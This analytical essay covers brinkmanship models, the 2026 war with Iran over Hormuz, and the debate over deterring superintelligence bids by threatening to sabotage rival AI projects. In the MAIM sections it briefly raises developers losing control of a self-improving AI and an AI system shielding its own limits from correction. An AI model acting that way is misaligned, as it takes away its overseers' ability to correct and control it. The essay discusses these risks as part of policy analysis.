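| 10 | 0 | −90 | 10% |
| 30 | 0 | −90 | 25% |
| 10 | −20 | −90 | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | −30 | 25% |

If concession is worth 0 and disaster −90, a side that gains 10 by winning will accept up to a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a side that gains 30 will accept up to 25 percent. The number of weapons on each side does not appear in the formula. In the third row, the prize is still 10 but conceding is worth −20, so the acceptable risk rises to 30 percent. A state fighting to keep what it has may therefore outlast a stronger one that only hopes to gain something.

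Strength can matter by reducing *D*, the harm of disaster. Kroenig defends nuclear superiority on this basis, arguing that a state that would suffer less in a war can risk more. In the last row, a side that stands to gain 10 has to cut that harm from 90 to 30 to match a rival that stands to gain 30. Such protection is hard to achieve against nuclear weapons. Powell cites one estimate that a single small bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defences would kill 40,000 people. He concludes that missile defences would make an opponent of the United States only modestly readier to back down unless they were very good. Unless they were extremely effective, they would also tend to raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because a better-protected government would press harder in a crisis.

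Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are risks. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk at which the loser quits. If both know which side is more resolute, the less resolute side has no reason to bid, so crises occur only when they are unsure. Even then, each side stops well short of its resolve, the most risk it would accept. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state with a resolve of 10 percent ends up running a risk of about 1.5 percent. Bidding higher would make the other side only somewhat more likely to quit first, which is not worth the extra danger.

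Powell thus agrees with supporters of dominance that a clear balance prevents crises, but unlike them he thinks it must be clear which side will accept more risk. That is harder for a government to measure than the number of missiles its rival has.

Barry Nalebuff's "neutrality of escalation" result makes control look even less valuable. In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) showed that the total risk two sides run does not depend on how fast a crisis becomes dangerous. Suppose one side will quit when the accumulated risk of disaster reaches 2 percent. That may take ten days in a slow crisis and two days in a fast one, but the same side quits at the same total risk. Neither side gains by speeding up the danger, and slowing it down only makes the crisis longer.

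The result holds only in a model where the players can choose nothing but when to stop. Powell points out that a side that expects to win at the present level of fighting would like to lower the risk of anything worse, but cannot do so in this model. He suggests that letting the players change how fast the risk rises might give escalation dominance the theoretical foundation it has lacked.

In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) proved that in every "contest of nerves", whatever the exact rules, a more resolved side takes more risk and on average does better. But governments in a crisis also send weapons, impose blockades and fly in supplies, and these measures cost money and change the outcome directly.

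In Kenkel and Schram's example, Defender chooses between a mild measure, which wins 40 percent of the disputed prize and carries a 5 percent risk of war, and a harsh one, which wins 75 percent and carries a 20 percent risk. If the measures cost nothing, a bold Defender picks the harsh one and a timid Defender the mild one. Kenkel and Schram then make the measures costly and assume that the bold Defender is also better at limited operations. The mild measure costs the bold Defender 0.1 and the harsh one 0.4, while they cost the timid Defender 0.45 and 0.5. The bold Defender now picks the mild measure because the harsh one costs it 0.3 more, and the timid Defender picks the harsh one because it costs only 0.05 more. An observer who judged resolve by how much risk each Defender ran would wrongly conclude that the timid one was more resolved.

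### More force, more risk

In the auction model, each side decides how long to hold out, and the fighting in the meantime has no effect on who wins. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds military power to the model by letting a challenger also decide how much of it to use. Using more makes success on the ground more likely but also raises the risk of disaster.

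A simplified example shows how this moves fighting to a lower level. Suppose success is worth 30 to the challenger, failure 0 and disaster −90. A raid has a 1 percent risk of disaster and otherwise succeeds 40 percent of the time, so it is worth about 11. An invasion that avoids disaster succeeds 70 percent of the time. If its risk of disaster is 5 percent, it is worth about 15 and the challenger invades. At 15 percent it is worth only about 4, so the challenger raids instead. The challenger switches from invading to raiding when the invasion's risk of disaster reaches about 9 percent.

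In Powell's full model, where neither side is sure of the other's resolve, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Powell calls a nuclear balance less stable when the trade-off between power and risk is sharper. A less stable balance makes fighting at high levels of violence less likely and fighting at low levels more likely. In the usual stability-instability paradox, a stable balance encourages conventional war in general. In Powell's version, the prediction is the same for large wars but reversed for small ones.

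Schram doubts that nuclear danger always makes states use less force. His argument starts from time: the longer a war lasts, the more chances there are for an accident. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war turns nuclear in his model is

*n* ÷ (*n* + *α* ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *n* is the rate at which fatal accidents happen and *α* sets how quickly battles decide the matter. With both set to 1, two evenly matched armies run a 20 percent risk. If one side would win nine times in ten, the risk is about 8 percent, because the war ends sooner. A state that fears escalation may then prefer to hit hard and finish. Schram reads the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019 this way.

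The stronger side can also look for an option between a gesture and an invasion. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed rival, but only if, among other things, the threatening state has an option that would work without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. A state can have more forces than its rival and still lack such an option.

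### What nuclear-armed rivals have done

Kroenig and Trager tested the paradox on every pair of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, with 624 observations, one for each pair in each year. They called a pair stable if both states could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. They measured conflict by counting militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and found 46.

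Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 percent of the years observed, compared with 4 percent for unstable pairs. After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, Kroenig and Trager estimated that moving from instability to stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 percent. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it compares two very small annual probabilities, 0.0005 and 0.005, whose 95 percent confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The unadjusted rates, which are more than twice as high for stable pairs, are a safer summary.

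The causation might also run the other way, since states that quarrel often have more reason to build missiles that can reach each other. When Kroenig and Trager controlled for each pair's predicted chance of becoming stable, the increase fell to about 400 percent. The link also remained when they dropped the U.S.-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs. But they predicted stability using only a general index of national power, so the control is a weak check on whether hostile states seek out stability.

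Supporters of dominance can also cite this finding. In the model behind the test, conventional war breaks out only when both sides would rather fight it than strike first with nuclear weapons. If one side has a strong enough reason to strike first, neither dares to start a conventional war. The unstable pairs in the data had fewer disputes, and they include pairs in which only one state could reach the other with nuclear weapons, a very one-sided balance. A large enough nuclear advantage may therefore prevent lower-level fighting. It also increases the danger of nuclear war if fighting does begin, and Kroenig and Trager advise the United States not to accept that danger. They recommend a stable balance between the major powers, with stronger conventional forces to deal with the smaller conflicts likely to follow.

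The data cannot settle the disagreement with Powell, because a show of force counts the same as a war. If stability made large wars more common and small clashes rarer, the count would not show this change.

### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a different kind of test, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and so could not rely on a stable nuclear balance for protection. It tested whether the side that was far stronger in the air could decide how the war went.

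Just before it started, Eisenstadt (2026), in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, argued that it could. In June 2025 Israel had bombed Iran for twelve days and the United States had struck three nuclear sites, but the regional war many had predicted did not follow. Eisenstadt concluded that Washington had overestimated the danger of all-out war and could exploit its "escalation dominance". He also warned that Iran often pushes back in another arena when blocked in one, and that its leaders might lash out without restraint if they believed their survival was at stake.

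The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. *The Middle East Power Paradox* (Stroul, 2026) reports that American aircraft flew more than 10,000 sorties and American forces hit over 130,000 targets before the ceasefire of 8 April. US Central Command reported destroying more than 85 percent of the facilities Iran used to make missiles and drones. Iran could not stop the bombing or reply in kind.

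Iran widened the war instead. *Why escalation favours Iran* (Pape, 2026) calls this horizontal escalation, in which a state spreads a conflict to new places and people rather than intensifying it where it is already losing. Iran struck or aimed at targets in at least nine countries, most of which hosted American forces, and attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *How to Finish the Job in Iran* (Gallant, 2026) reports that by late March drone strikes on a few tankers, the threat of mines and the collapse of insurance had cut tanker traffic by more than 90 percent, and oil had reached $120 a barrel. Gallant, a former Israeli defence minister, wanted to escalate further by seizing Kharg Island, but he still wrote that Iran had shifted the battlefield from military targets to the world economy.

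Washington then faced choices it had not planned for. In March, *The Strait of Hormuz shows us the biggest flaw* (Duffy, 2026) listed them: a longer and larger military commitment, pressure on reluctant allies, emergency economic measures that would wear off, or a declaration of success with the strait still closed. Iran could not win the air war, but it could make fighting it from the Gulf more dangerous. *The end of the American way of war* (Talmadge and Karlin, 2026) adds that the war undermined the belief that American bases and warships near an enemy are safe from attack.

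Part of this may have been a mistake rather than a limit on what superior force can do. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, cite officials who said that the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait and could probably have prevented the closure by placing ships there from the start. If so, the United States lacked an advantage on that rung because it had not prepared one. But American planners had for decades named Hormuz as the main risk of a war with Iran, so the mistake would show how easily a side with many advantages can neglect the place where its rival will choose to fight.

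The same two armed forces had fought eight months earlier, and that war had stayed short. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran deliberately kept options in reserve in the earlier fighting while it studied American and Israeli missile defences, and that some observers mistook this for weakness. The stakes had also changed. Pape argues that killing a regime's leader gives the survivors a strong reason to widen the war quickly, to prove they still can. In the resolve formula, conceding had become much worse. If winning is worth 10, disaster −90 and conceding −60, a side will accept up to a 70 percent risk of disaster, compared with 10 percent when conceding is worth 0. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War* also argues that the contest is over who will endure more pain, and that a state fighting for its existence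 has more reason to endure it than a distant power that chose the war.

Pape presents the Vietnam and Kosovo wars as precedents. North Vietnam could not match American bombing, but in January 1968 its forces and their southern allies attacked more than 100 cities and towns in the South, which helped to turn American opinion against the war. Kosovo supports his argument less well. Serbia answered NATO's bombing in 1999 by driving out half the province's population, and the bombing, planned for three days, lasted 78. But the Serbian president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave way when NATO prepared to invade and his ally Russia pressed him to settle. NATO had convinced him that it would escalate to a level of fighting at which he expected to lose.

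The United States did not find one in Iran. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, and in July Shuker and Milburn wrote that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. Fighting had resumed by then or soon after. *From Hormuz to the Red Sea*, a commentary by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, includes ship-tracking data showing that three vessels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz on 22–24 July, while Iran was striking American positions in Jordan, Kuwait and Bahrain. A second truce followed, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither pause had become a lasting agreement.

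The United States has since extended the contest to the economy. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a US naval blockade of Iranian ports, with American forces escorting tankers through a strait where Iran reports ships hitting mines. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in December 2026 that, according to the US Treasury, Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August. A Treasury official argued that time was now on America's side and called Iran's attacks on shipping a desperate reaction. The Washington Institute counted 33 such attacks in November. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) put traffic at five or six ships a day, down from a prewar level of more than 3,600 a month.

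Kroenig judged in the summer that the United States had won "on points" because it had badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme, armed forces, arms industry and leadership. Drezner quotes Kroenig's essay in his newsletter, *Drezner's World*, and questions whether those were really Trump's goals. Kroenig is right about the damage, but ships passed freely through the Strait of Hormuz before the war and almost none do now. Kelanic (2026), in *A security dilemma made worse*, regards the strait as a newly realised problem because Iran has seen what closing it can do, and recommends that the United States disengage.

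Iran succeeded in moving the war to shipping, but that has not given it control either. The United States answered with a blockade that Iran has not broken. Air superiority let the United States decide how much of Iran to bomb, but Iran could still use its geography to decide whether ordinary ships would sail. By early December neither government had been able to make the other stop.

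## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from bidding for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. States would treat one another's most dangerous AI projects much as the United States and Israel treated Iran's nuclear program before the war of 2026. The two countries spent years trying to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, through sabotage and then bombing.

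*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, warns that a nation about to wield superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, would be a "national security emergency" for its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. The most likely route to superintelligence is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. This could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The developers might also lose control of the result, which would endanger their allies as well as their enemies. A rival's bid for superintelligence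 therefore threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or goes wrong.

The threatened response has several levels. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, gives two reasons to move through them in order. Doing so gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker find out whether a mild attack was enough. The table lists each level with the main doubt critics have raised about it.

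| Level | What the threatening state does | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the rival's chips, data centres and researchers | The rival may take it for theft |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils a training run, the long computation that produces a model | The developer can restart from a saved copy |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disables the project's computers | The rival may answer with force |
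| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power supply | There are many targets, and a strike may start a war |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks things unrelated to AI | Neither side may be able to stop |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommended measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and leave them unfortified. Inspections, eventually AI-assisted, would let each side distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

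### A threat that expires

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, MAIM threatens to stop a rival from succeeding, so the threat is useful only until the rival succeeds. Mazarr, a RAND strategist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack, which would in effect give it a veto over the other side's strategy. He had already criticised the proposal in 2025 with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because it makes the first strike official policy.

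Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't think it counts against their argument. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they expect it to hold only "for some years", until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. MAIM therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike or a reliable way to tell who attacked.

The leading AI projects are already running, so a government that tells a rival to stop one is attempting compellence, and the rival would have to back down in front of its own public and investors. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons did not make such demands more successful, which is a bad sign for a threat that relies on weaker weapons.

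### When losing the project is not enough

The sharpest of the RAND objections concerns the size of the penalty. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a state called Leader gets 6 if it develops AI slowly alongside its rival, and 10 if it makes a bid for superintelligence and succeeds. If sabotage stops the bid, Leader gets 6 minus some extra loss, such as wrecked buildings or a wider conflict. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the bid. The threat deters Leader only if *s* is greater than

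gain from success ÷ (gain from success + extra loss).

| Gain from success | Extra loss if sabotage works | Chance of stopping the bid needed to deter Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Sabotage would have to be certain to work |
| 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |

The first row shows the RAND objection. If failure leaves Leader exactly where restraint would have, any chance of success makes the bid worthwhile. The fourth row shows a problem that MIRI raised. Supporters of MAIM stress how much a state could gain from superintelligence, but the more it could gain, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

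Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It might also choose a less alarming way to develop AI. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs once it foresaw how other states would react.

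Their better argument is that the threat should apply only to a recursion, not to AI development in general. A state that gives up the recursion then keeps its ordinary AI industry, while one that attempts it risks losing the data centres that industry runs on. A state therefore loses more by being sabotaged than by holding back, and the extra loss in the formula is well above zero. This works only if the threatening state can tell the two kinds of project apart and would leave the ordinary kind alone.

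### Seeing a bid in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, doubts that a government can track a rival's AI progress well enough for threats of sabotage to work as a deterrent. A foreign government can count chips and data centres and estimate computing power, but better algorithms and better use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, because a spy who learns how close a project is may also learn how to copy it. Each side also has a reason to spread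 false reports that understate its progress.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. Or it might miss a new model design that put China ahead.

States would often strike harmless projects even with good intelligence. Suppose a state watches 200 foreign projects, of which 10 are real bids for superintelligence. Its analysts recognise 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly raise the alarm over 10 percent of the ordinary projects. They raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 32 percent of alarms are correct. Suppose also that a strike would do the state 30 units of harm, that rule by a rival would do it 100, and that a strike would certainly stop the project. Striking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid is above 30 percent. A government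 that reasoned carefully would strike after every alarm, and about two strikes in three would hit a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM did not create the problem. They also argue that intelligence services will watch rival projects anyway, and that MAIM's inspections would give them a clearer view. The first point is right, since a frightened government might strike even without a written doctrine, but a doctrine also tells the other side what to expect. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack once it believes superintelligence is near, and so decides to attack first. Mazarr and his colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

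MIRI identified a gap in the reply about inspections. According to the proposal, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI sees two ways around this problem. A state could threaten something other than AI projects until its rival admits inspectors, which the rival would regard as blackmail. Or states could set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to observe, and limiting them would hold back advanced AI altogether. MIRI accepts that consequence, but most governments have shown no sign of doing so.

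### Where the line is

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China would decide that a gradual American advance had gone too far. A state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war to its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their proposal does name a line, the intelligence recursion. They think sabotage is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation on its own. They also deny that a line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments can clarify a vague line by talking, and if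 talking fails, a mild act of sabotage can show that the rival has crossed it.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because, although the line there may be vague, the United States would notice a blackout at once. A recursion could begin inside an ordinary-looking data centre, with software that programmers already use. MIRI points out that a model that is good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, even without being trained for it. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools. They cannot reliably predict these gains, and a foreign government has to guess at them from a distance.

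The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would go. MIRI cites people who think it could go too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections it would take months or years, which leaves time for sabotage. If it proved too quick for that, they would use inspections to enforce earlier lines with a wider margin, which would bring them close to MIRI's own proposal.

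Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps rather than at a single moment, in some fields long before others, with years of testing and manufacturing between an AI discovery and a usable weapon. Wildeford and Delaney give other reasons to doubt that one country could dominate the rest. China might steal the leading American models, and either country could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. A commenter on their essay, defending MAIM, replies that stealing a model is also a form of sabotage because it shrinks the leader's advantage.

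If Mazarr is right, there is little to deter, and the danger comes from leaders who believe otherwise. He concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. RAND has studied the role of perceptions in exercises where participants advise a simulated National Security Adviser during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in an exercise about rival national AI projects, participants who believed the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

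### Would sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are easy to sabotage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a government could not easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply of the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could cut it off for months or years.

MIRI agrees that a state could damage a rival's AI project but doubts the damage would last. Developers watch training runs closely, and if someone corrupts one they can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Attacks on AI hardware would be limited in a similar way because organisations run different equipment and staff can switch off the power when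 something goes wrong. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

MIRI also reports on two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI's writer had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these games. A few games among people who already think about AI risk are weak evidence about how governments would act, but the pattern resembles the limited conflict in the island game.

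### Data centres under fire

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence about what happens when a state bombs a data centre. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites were supporting enemy intelligence work. The Guards also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region as targets, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, citing CNN, reported that by August Iran and the United States had between them struck at least five data centres in the Gulf, and Iran had hit Amazon's Bahrain site a second time.

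Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centres in the autumn. A Russian attack destroyed one in Kyiv on 23 September. Mint's *Decoded* reports that in October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian attacks. The drones then struck one that the bank Sberbank was building. The three Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia chips, which export restrictions make hard for Russia to replace. The largest site, in Kaluga, had a capacity of 63 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* quotes Russian state media as saying that the attack put several of its modules completely out of operation.

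Nobody publicly justified any of these strikes as a way to prevent superintelligence. Iran accused Amazon of helping its enemies fight, and Ukraine was responding to attacks on its own facilities. The strikes therefore can't show whether the threat of sabotage deters a government from racing, though they do provide evidence about how vulnerable the buildings are.

The damage was out of proportion to the weapons. Drones started fires, authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported in September that damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months. Amazon said that month that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites. Centres built for advanced AI are far larger, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at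 least $50 billion. Emirati leaders had announced a five-gigawatt complex near Iran, which would cost at least $250 billion at that price. OpenAI had agreed to be its first tenant but had not yet signed a lease.

But most of Amazon's customers used backups to resume operating in other regions. The Kyiv centre belonged to the hosting company MiroHost, which had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Losing the building affected only about one customer in twenty, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Scientific American*. So Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about the single building, and MIRI about the whole network. A leading AI project falls between these cases because it can store copies of its model anywhere, but it cannot rent tens of thousands of specialised chips as easily as a web host finds spare servers.

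These attacks may also have made it easier to strike the next data centre. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most people saw training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expected such norms to change as governments understood what superintelligence could do. The norm against striking data centres has instead weakened because several governments now treat them as ordinary targets in wars that are not about AI.

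### Who could control the escalation

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more serious still. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage an American project would not be credible.

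Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. This is true of the state doing the sabotage, but the objection is about retaliation by its victim. They come closer to an answer when they dispute which side is the aggressor. The RAND critics had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is a form of self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe that the other is the aggressor. A government will take far more risk when it thinks conceding would be ruinous, and here both might think so.

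They also say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out. This is plausible, because a developer who expects a project to fail has less reason to start it. But they want mild sabotage to warn the rival that it has gone too far. A developer who blames faulty chips for a ruined training run receives no warning, and one who blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. Untraceable attacks are therefore safer for the attacker but much less useful for controlling escalation.

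The side with escalation dominance could also change as the project advances. At the level of sabotage, a state with a small AI industry has an advantage, because it has few data centres to lose if its rival retaliates in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia might even prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. At higher levels the leader may have the advantage; the United States, for example, has powerful conventional forces and a large nuclear arsenal. If the project succeeds, the leader might dominate at every level. A weaker rival that expects this has a reason to act early, when it knows least about the project.

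The risk of escalation also depends on where the target is. A strike on the rival's homeland crosses one of Kahn's six great thresholds, but American companies also have data centres in other countries. Iran hit Amazon buildings outside the United States, and a state that wanted to slow an American AI project might likewise target its sites abroad. That would be safer than striking the United States, but it would hardly stop a project whose main sites were there.

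Escalation is harder still to control because governments don't run most of the projects. Companies build the leading American models, so an American president who wanted to give way to a Chinese threat would have to make them stop. Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's work from the state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google's DeepMind in the game of Go as a sign of American state power.

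### Hidden and scattered projects

A state that fears sabotage can hide its project, bury it or spread it over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as a serious alternative for the United States, which could fortify its AI projects, keep rivals uncertain about its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear rules. Emirati officials have already suggested building data centres underground with drone defences beside them.

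Hendrycks and Khoja expect developers to leave their projects open to some kinds of sabotage, because protecting against every kind takes time and money and puts a developer behind rivals who don't. But protection takes less time and money as technology improves. If developers learn to train a model across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms let them use fewer chips, there will be no single large building to threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI-assisted inspections could take over from threats of sabotage by then. Arnold objects that those tools do not exist and may not arrive before progress has passed the critical point. The comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states which value the balance might agree to keep their computing power concentrated even after they no longer need to. Such a promise would be unusual, since each state would be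 deliberately leaving its most valuable industry exposed.

The threat could thus encourage the kind of project that it is least able to stop. Concealment also makes the remaining evidence harder to interpret. In the example with 200 projects, if secrecy lowers the share of real bids that analysts recognise from 90 to 50 percent and false alarms stay the same, analysts catch 5 real bids and raise 19 false alarms, so an alarm is right only 21 percent of the time. That is below the 30 percent at which a strike becomes worthwhile, so a careful government would hold back. This would spare some harmless projects but let every real bid go ahead. If the government believed that real bids had become more common, it might resume striking on the same poor evidence.

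### Surviving the race, or promising restraint

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, states would make themselves hard to hurt. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch rival programmes closely and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that a country that came second in the race to AGI would not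 face disaster. It is not meant to win that race or slow it.

Both proposals reduce what a rival gains by attacking and how much a state needs to fear falling behind. This addresses the problem of the expiring threat, because a state that can survive second place has no deadline for striking. It doesn't address the case that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja, in which one country's lead grows too quickly for any preparation to be enough. If developers lose control of a recursion, resilience can also do little except limit the damage. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends largely on whether one expects AI to advance in Mazarr's many small steps or in a sudden jump.

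States cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, Hendrycks and Khoja assert. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could earn that trust. To earn it, the United States, as the leading state, would have to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could.

Ordinary signals of good intentions work badly here. Suppose that a restrained government would pay 30 to avoid a preventive war, while an aggressive government would pay 30 for that and another 100 for the chance to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive government would then match anything the restrained one spent to prove its good faith. Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word, such as forfeiting assets held by a third party. In this example the assets would have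 to be worth more than 100. They might need to be worth far more, because losing sums that look enormous today might not deter a country made rich by AI. Intentions can also change, as when a new president takes office or overwhelming power tempts the current one.

A stronger promise would make the aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest explain that this is out of reach for now because developers can't make a model refuse reliably, and rivals could not easily check that it would. The model might still help invent a technology with military uses or build a successor without the same limits. A system that protected its own limits from change would also be harder to correct if something were wrong with it.

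Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is unsure about several things. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 75 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined probability is 36 percent. If China again rates the harm from a preventive strike at 30 and from domination at 100, it strikes, because the expected harm from waiting is 36. Lowering the last estimate to 45 percent reduces the combined probability to 27 percent, and China holds back. American promises can therefore make a difference without being fully convincing. Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, including regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

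Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think that preventive war is especially plausible if states cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. They favour cooperation, perhaps alongside "carefully crafted deterrence measures", over trying to win the race. But cooperation and deterrence can interfere with each other. To prove that it has no secret project, the United States might have to let China track large amounts of computing power on American soil. Mazarr's plan combines reassurance with hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, and a rival that found a hidden data centre could not easily tell whether it was meant to survive an attack or to win the race.

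## Whether AI companies can restrain one another

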